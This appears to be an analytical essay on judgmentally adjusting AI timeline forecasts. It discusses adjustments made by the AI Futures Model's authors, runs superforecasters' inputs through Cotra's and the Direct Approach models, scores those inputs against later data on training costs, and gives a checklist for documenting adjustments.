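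Other studies differ on when judgment helps most. In a retail field experiment, *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023) found that people improved machine forecasts most when the horizon was long and uncertainty was low. But the Kansas City Fed cites research showing that judgment improved British economic forecasts during the 2008–10 financial crisis, when uncertainty was extremely high. AI timelines combine high uncertainty with horizons much longer than those in retail, so neither result settles whether it is wise to adjust a model's forecasts of them.

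The finding about direction doesn't carry over simply to AI either. Companies hope for higher sales, but people differ on which AI date they hope for. An executive raising money gains from an early date, while somebody who fears AI may want a late one. The closest equivalent to distrusting increases is for forecasters to demand more evidence for any adjustment towards the date they or their audience prefer.

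The retailer's staff made a different mistake. Their upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65% because they were estimating how much stock would cover nearly any level of demand, rather than likely sales, and still calling the number a forecast. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) reports that people do this even when told not to. Someone who moves an AGI date from 2035 to 2030 because it would be prudent to be ready by then has made the same mistake. That caution belongs in the plan, which can use the date by which the forecast gives a 10% chance of AGI.

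### Three authors adjust their own model

In August 2026, the AI Futures Model's three authors each published the model's output with their own parameters, then an all-things-considered forecast that adjusted it. The AI Futures Project's account of the adjustments is unusually open, and it shows how hard such changes are to justify.

Lifland moved his date for the Automated Coder later because the model may contain unnoticed mistakes and because it assumes that training data improve in step with algorithms. He guessed that modelling data separately would lengthen timelines a little. He also pointed to his record with the project's 2025 model. That model gave a median of December 2028 for the superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, but he moved his own median to 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate.

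But no superhuman coder has arrived, so Lifland is checking his old adjustment against his present opinion. If "2030" means the middle of that year, he moved the date 18 months later. The change will help only if the superhuman coder arrives after about September 2029, halfway between the two dates. If it arrives in December 2029, J will be 18 ÷ 12, or 1.5, meaning the adjustment helped but went too far. If it arrives in December 2027, J will be −1.5. Three months after Lifland wrote this, he and his colleagues published the median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. If that median is roughly right, he moved the superhuman coder date in the wrong direction.

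Unknown mistakes are a good reason to widen a forecast, but moving it later requires a further argument. One such argument is that models tend to leave out steps that take time. The AI Futures Model, for example, left out retraining time until August. Software projects also overrun much more often than they finish early. But the speed-up inferred in November was much larger than the model predicted, so the largest mistake found so far may have made its dates too late.

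Halstead thought the model was overconfident, so he lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. If we fit one lognormal curve, a common shape for waiting times, to the model's two figures and another to his, the median moves from about June 2028 to December 2028 and the distribution becomes nearly 30% wider.

Halstead gave two reasons for an earlier date: the model's data on computing were eight months old, and he had become more optimistic about investment. He also gave reasons for a later one. Progress might slow if AI systems' judgment and trustworthiness improve less quickly than their technical skill, although he noted that the uplift trend should already include some of that effect. He cited "unknown unknowns" as well. He didn't estimate the effect of each factor separately, so a reader who disagrees with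 him about investment can't tell how much to change the 60%.

Explicit numbers can give the same result. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model is badly wrong, and that if it is, the Automated Coder has a 20% chance of arriving by January 2030 and a 40% chance by January 2035. Then the overall probabilities are 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60% and 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%. Nothing suggests that Halstead reasoned this way, but anyone who thinks a 20% chance of serious error is too low can use a higher number and recalculate.

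Halstead was much more explicit about the period after the Automated Coder. The model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips, and that help should shorten the wait for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. He therefore capped the wait in each simulation at ten, five or two years, or not at all, with equal chances. He also gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum wait, to allow for delays the model might have missed. These numbers are guesses too, but he gave a reason for each, and anyone can change them.

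Kokotajlo made the smallest adjustment. He moved his model's date one month earlier because the pace of events relative to *AI 2027* pointed to mid-2027, and he became slightly more confident because the methods based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue had given almost the same answer. If his model's date was close to the May 2028 of the simple uplift calculation, a one-month shift gives the pace of events a weight of about a tenth. The shift is far too small to matter when the uncertainty is measured in years.

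The gain in confidence depends on how independent the three methods are. All three use the same projection of effective compute and depend on Kokotajlo's general expectations. He chose the parameters without working out the dates they implied, but to estimate how much revenue an AI company will have when the Automated Coder arrives, or how long a task AI will be able to complete by then, he has to imagine the world at that time. Someone who expects the Automated Coder in two years is likely to choose levels that current trends will reach in about two years.

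Suppose each method has a typical error of 18 months. If the errors were unrelated, the average of the three methods would have a typical error of about 10 months. If each pair of errors had a correlation of 0.8, the average's typical error would be about 17 months, hardly better than one method alone. Because the methods have so much in common, the true figure is probably closer to 17 months. A better test would have three people each set the parameters of one method without seeing the others' choices.

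### Superforecasters' numbers in Cotra's model

People can supply a model's inputs, which avoids having to adjust its final date. Three XPT questions resembled inputs to Cotra's biological anchors model, so *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put the superforecasters' medians into her spreadsheet and left her estimate of the training requirement unchanged. Each question was answered by 31 or 32 superforecasters.

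| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| That cost doubles every | 2.5 years (2 at first, then slower) | 8.4 years |
| Better algorithms halve the requirement every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

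The two columns don't measure quite the same things. The XPT asked for the retail price of a chip, while Cotra allowed for big companies paying a half or a third as much. She also included savings specific to AI, such as those from less precise arithmetic. The XPT's question on algorithms covered only image recognition up to 2030, while Cotra's figure was for transformative AI.

The spending forecasts differed mostly because they relied on different reasoning. Many superforecasters multiplied the current cost of a large run by a modest factor. Their teams wrote that costs had stayed near $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting budgets and that a shortage of text would keep models small. Cotra started from what a company or country could afford to pay for a transformative system and worked backwards.

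Cotra's model then gave these probabilities that the required computation would be affordable:

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median for transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters' medians | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters' most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters' most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

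The aggressive row combines the cheapest hardware, highest spending and fastest algorithms that the typical superforecaster considered plausible, and it still gives a lower probability than Cotra's best guess. Spending growth made the most difference, followed by the price of computation.

### How the inputs turned out

The superforecasters expected the largest training run at the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. GPT-4 had already exceeded that when it appeared in March 2023, less than five months after the tournament closed. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that training GPT-4 cost $40 million.

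The superforecasters were even further off on growth. At their predicted doubling time of 8.4 years, a cost of $35 million would reach about $300 million in 2050. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and shows that the cost of the most expensive run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to about $400 million if GPT-4 cost $40 million. These estimates are uncertain, but developers seem to have passed the superforecasters' figure for 2050 about 24 years early.

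Cotra instead set the starting level too high. Her figures imply a run costing about $1.7 billion by mid-2026, roughly four times too much, while the superforecasters' imply about $40 million, ten times too little. Both expected costs to grow too slowly. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* finds 2.4-fold yearly growth since 2016, and *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) finds even faster growth for the largest models. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year, though that covers much more than single training runs.

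Hardware was also cheaper than either Cotra or the superforecasters had forecast. Epoch AI estimated that it provided about 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar by 2023. That is slightly more than Cotra forecast for 2025. It is also six times what the superforecasters forecast for 2024, and outside their 90% range.

The superforecasters predicted algorithmic progress more accurately than Cotra did. They expected the compute requirement to halve every 1.6 years, which is a 1.5-fold gain each year. Cotra's forecast implied a gain of 1.2- to 1.4-fold, and Epoch AI measured about threefold. Cotra had used judgment to lengthen the 16-month halving time in her main source. Measured on a logarithmic scale, with 2.5 years as her typical halving time and threefold growth as the outcome, this adjustment has a J of about −0.4. The unadjusted trend was also too slow, but it would have been more accurate than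 either forecast.

Newer research makes the outcome less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less computation and found yearly efficiency gains from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but it calls this method quite unreliable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that the gain depends on how much computation a developer uses. One estimate puts the gain over a decade at 22,000-fold, or 2.7-fold a year, but for very small training runs it could be only 20-fold, or about 1.35-fold a year. That may help explain why data from AlexNet, a small system by today's standards, suggested such slow progress.

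The same paper attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to the transformer, the design that language models now use. A yearly rate averages over rare jumps like this, so people forecasting the rate for the next few years are partly guessing whether another jump will come.

Every estimate of effective compute growth that uses recent data is still far above what either set of inputs implies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts growth from pretraining alone at over tenfold a year, and cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements after pretraining contribute another threefold. The superforecasters' three rates multiply to about twofold a year.

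Replacing one person's guesses with the medians of about thirty skilled forecasters therefore made this model worse, mainly because the forecasters misjudged spending. But asking for inputs had a large advantage over asking for a date, because people could check the inputs much sooner. Anyone who compared them with events in early 2023 could see that one of the most important was wrong, while nobody can yet score a forecast for 2090.

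### When the parts and the whole disagree

Hadshar repeated the exercise with the Direct Approach, which estimates the training requirement from scaling laws. Epoch AI's default inputs at the time gave a median arrival date of 2036 for transformative AI. The superforecasters' inputs moved the median to 2065, with a 53% chance of arrival by 2070. Spending growth again mattered most. Epoch AI's range was 34% to 91% a year, and the superforecasters' was 6% to 11%. Spending has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, an annual increase of 140%.

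The superforecasters' inputs imply a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 in Cotra's model and 53% in the Direct Approach. When the organisers asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75%. The experts' inputs imply 65% in the Direct Approach, but they gave 16% when asked directly.

Part of the gap arises because the direct question was about explosive growth, while Cotra's model gives only the chance that developers can afford the computation. In the same survey, superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. If growth that fast would require AGI, their forecasts imply a 29% chance (3.75 ÷ 13) that it would follow in time. These forecasts are coherent because someone can expect AI to replace human labour cheaply and still think that regulation, construction and slow adoption would keep growth below 15%.

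The superforecasters may have rejected Cotra's training requirement, which no XPT question covered. That could explain the remaining drop from 35% to 13%. With their inputs, her model reaches 13% in about 2042, 28 years earlier than their answer to the AGI question implies. Their forecasts of price and spending imply that the computation a developer can buy grows about 1.3-fold a year, or about a thousandfold over 28 years. Someone could therefore consistently give both those forecasts and the 13% if they thought AGI needed a thousand times more computation than Cotra estimated, or more than that if algorithms kept improving. This wouldn't be an extreme view, because the requirements for her own medium and long horizons differ by about that much.

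The remaining explanation is incoherence, and there is direct evidence of it. One example is the lower probability for 2100 than for 2070. The answers about 2070 and 2072 also differ by more than two extra years can explain. About 26% of superforecasters put the probability of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, while about 38% agreed that AGI would arrive by the end of 2072. Among experts, the figures were 36% and 61%.

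The inconsistency also makes the step from 35% to 13% hard to interpret. In the tournament, superforecasters' answers to the Bostrom question implied roughly 42% by 2070, which is higher than the model's 35%. If those answers reflect their views, they did not dispute Cotra's training requirement, and the whole gap comes from what they expected AGI to do to the economy. The definition is therefore the best-supported explanation, but whether they also rejected the requirement is unknown.

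The superforecasters' forecast of low spending probably depended on their doubts about AI, so it would be a mistake to treat 35% as their actual belief. People who expect no transformative system for a century have little reason to expect companies to spend billions of dollars on training one. If the superforecasters had accepted Cotra's requirement, they would probably have predicted more spending, and the model would have given a figure above 35%. An organiser who wants inputs for a model should therefore ask for them under the model's assumptions, for example by asking how much companies would spend by 2040 if a run of a given size were enough to automate most work.

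A gap of this kind is most useful while the forecaster is still available to explain it. The organiser can ask one person for each step as well as the total:

1. How likely is it that developers can afford the model's required computation by 2070?
2. If they can, how likely is AGI by then?
3. If AGI exists by then, how likely is it that world output has grown by more than 15% in a year?

Suppose a panellist who has already given 4% for explosive growth by 2070 answers 35%, 60% and 50% for the three steps. These multiply to 10.5%. AGI might also arrive with less computation than the model requires, which could only raise that figure, so at least one of the four answers has to change. If the panellist lowers the second step to 25%, the disagreement is about the training requirement or the model's whole approach. If the panellist lowers the third to 20%, the disagreement is about economics,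 and further research on computing would not resolve it. If the panellist raises the original 4% to 10%, that answer was probably a quick impression. The organiser should let the panellist choose which answer to change, because the arithmetic doesn't show which is wrong.

### Putting an adjustment in writing

People can learn from an adjustment only if someone writes down the reasons for it, which takes a few minutes. Fildes and Goodwin describe a survey of 149 forecasters in which 69% said their companies recorded the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively.

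1. **Save the model's output first.** Record the date, version and parameters before discussing any changes. Without this number, nobody can calculate J.
2. **Name what the model leaves out.** OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments* advises adjusting only for important information that the model lacks, and notes that having to justify a change discourages unnecessary ones. "The date feels too early" is not a missing factor, and neither is anything the trend already includes.
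3. **Give each factor its own size.** State the chance that it matters and what the forecast would be if it did. Foresight's *When and How Should Statistical Forecasts be Judgmentally Adjusted?* recommends breaking the adjustment into parts and having more than one person estimate it.
4. **Drop tiny changes.** A shift of one month in a forecast that is uncertain by years can't be tested and won't affect any decision.
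5. **Choose an early measurement that will score it.** It should be something for which the model and the adjusted forecast predict different values.

Lifland's concern about data is an example. The model gives a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. The forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a shortage of good training data will lengthen the doubling time of coding uplift minus 1 from 5 months to 7.5, which would lower the 70% to 50%. The adjusted probability is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 50%, or 64%.

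The forecaster can score this adjustment long before 2030. From a starting uplift of 2 in August 2026, Kokotajlo's inputs imply an uplift of 5 in June 2027, and the slower rate implies about 3.5. Weighting these by 70% and 30% gives an adjusted forecast of about 4.6. If a careful experiment that month measures an uplift of 4, J is (4.6 − 5) ÷ (4 − 5), or 0.4, which means the forecaster was right to adjust for slower growth but should have adjusted by more. If the experiment measures 6, J is −0.4, and the forecaster should drop the adjustment unless there is new evidence for it.
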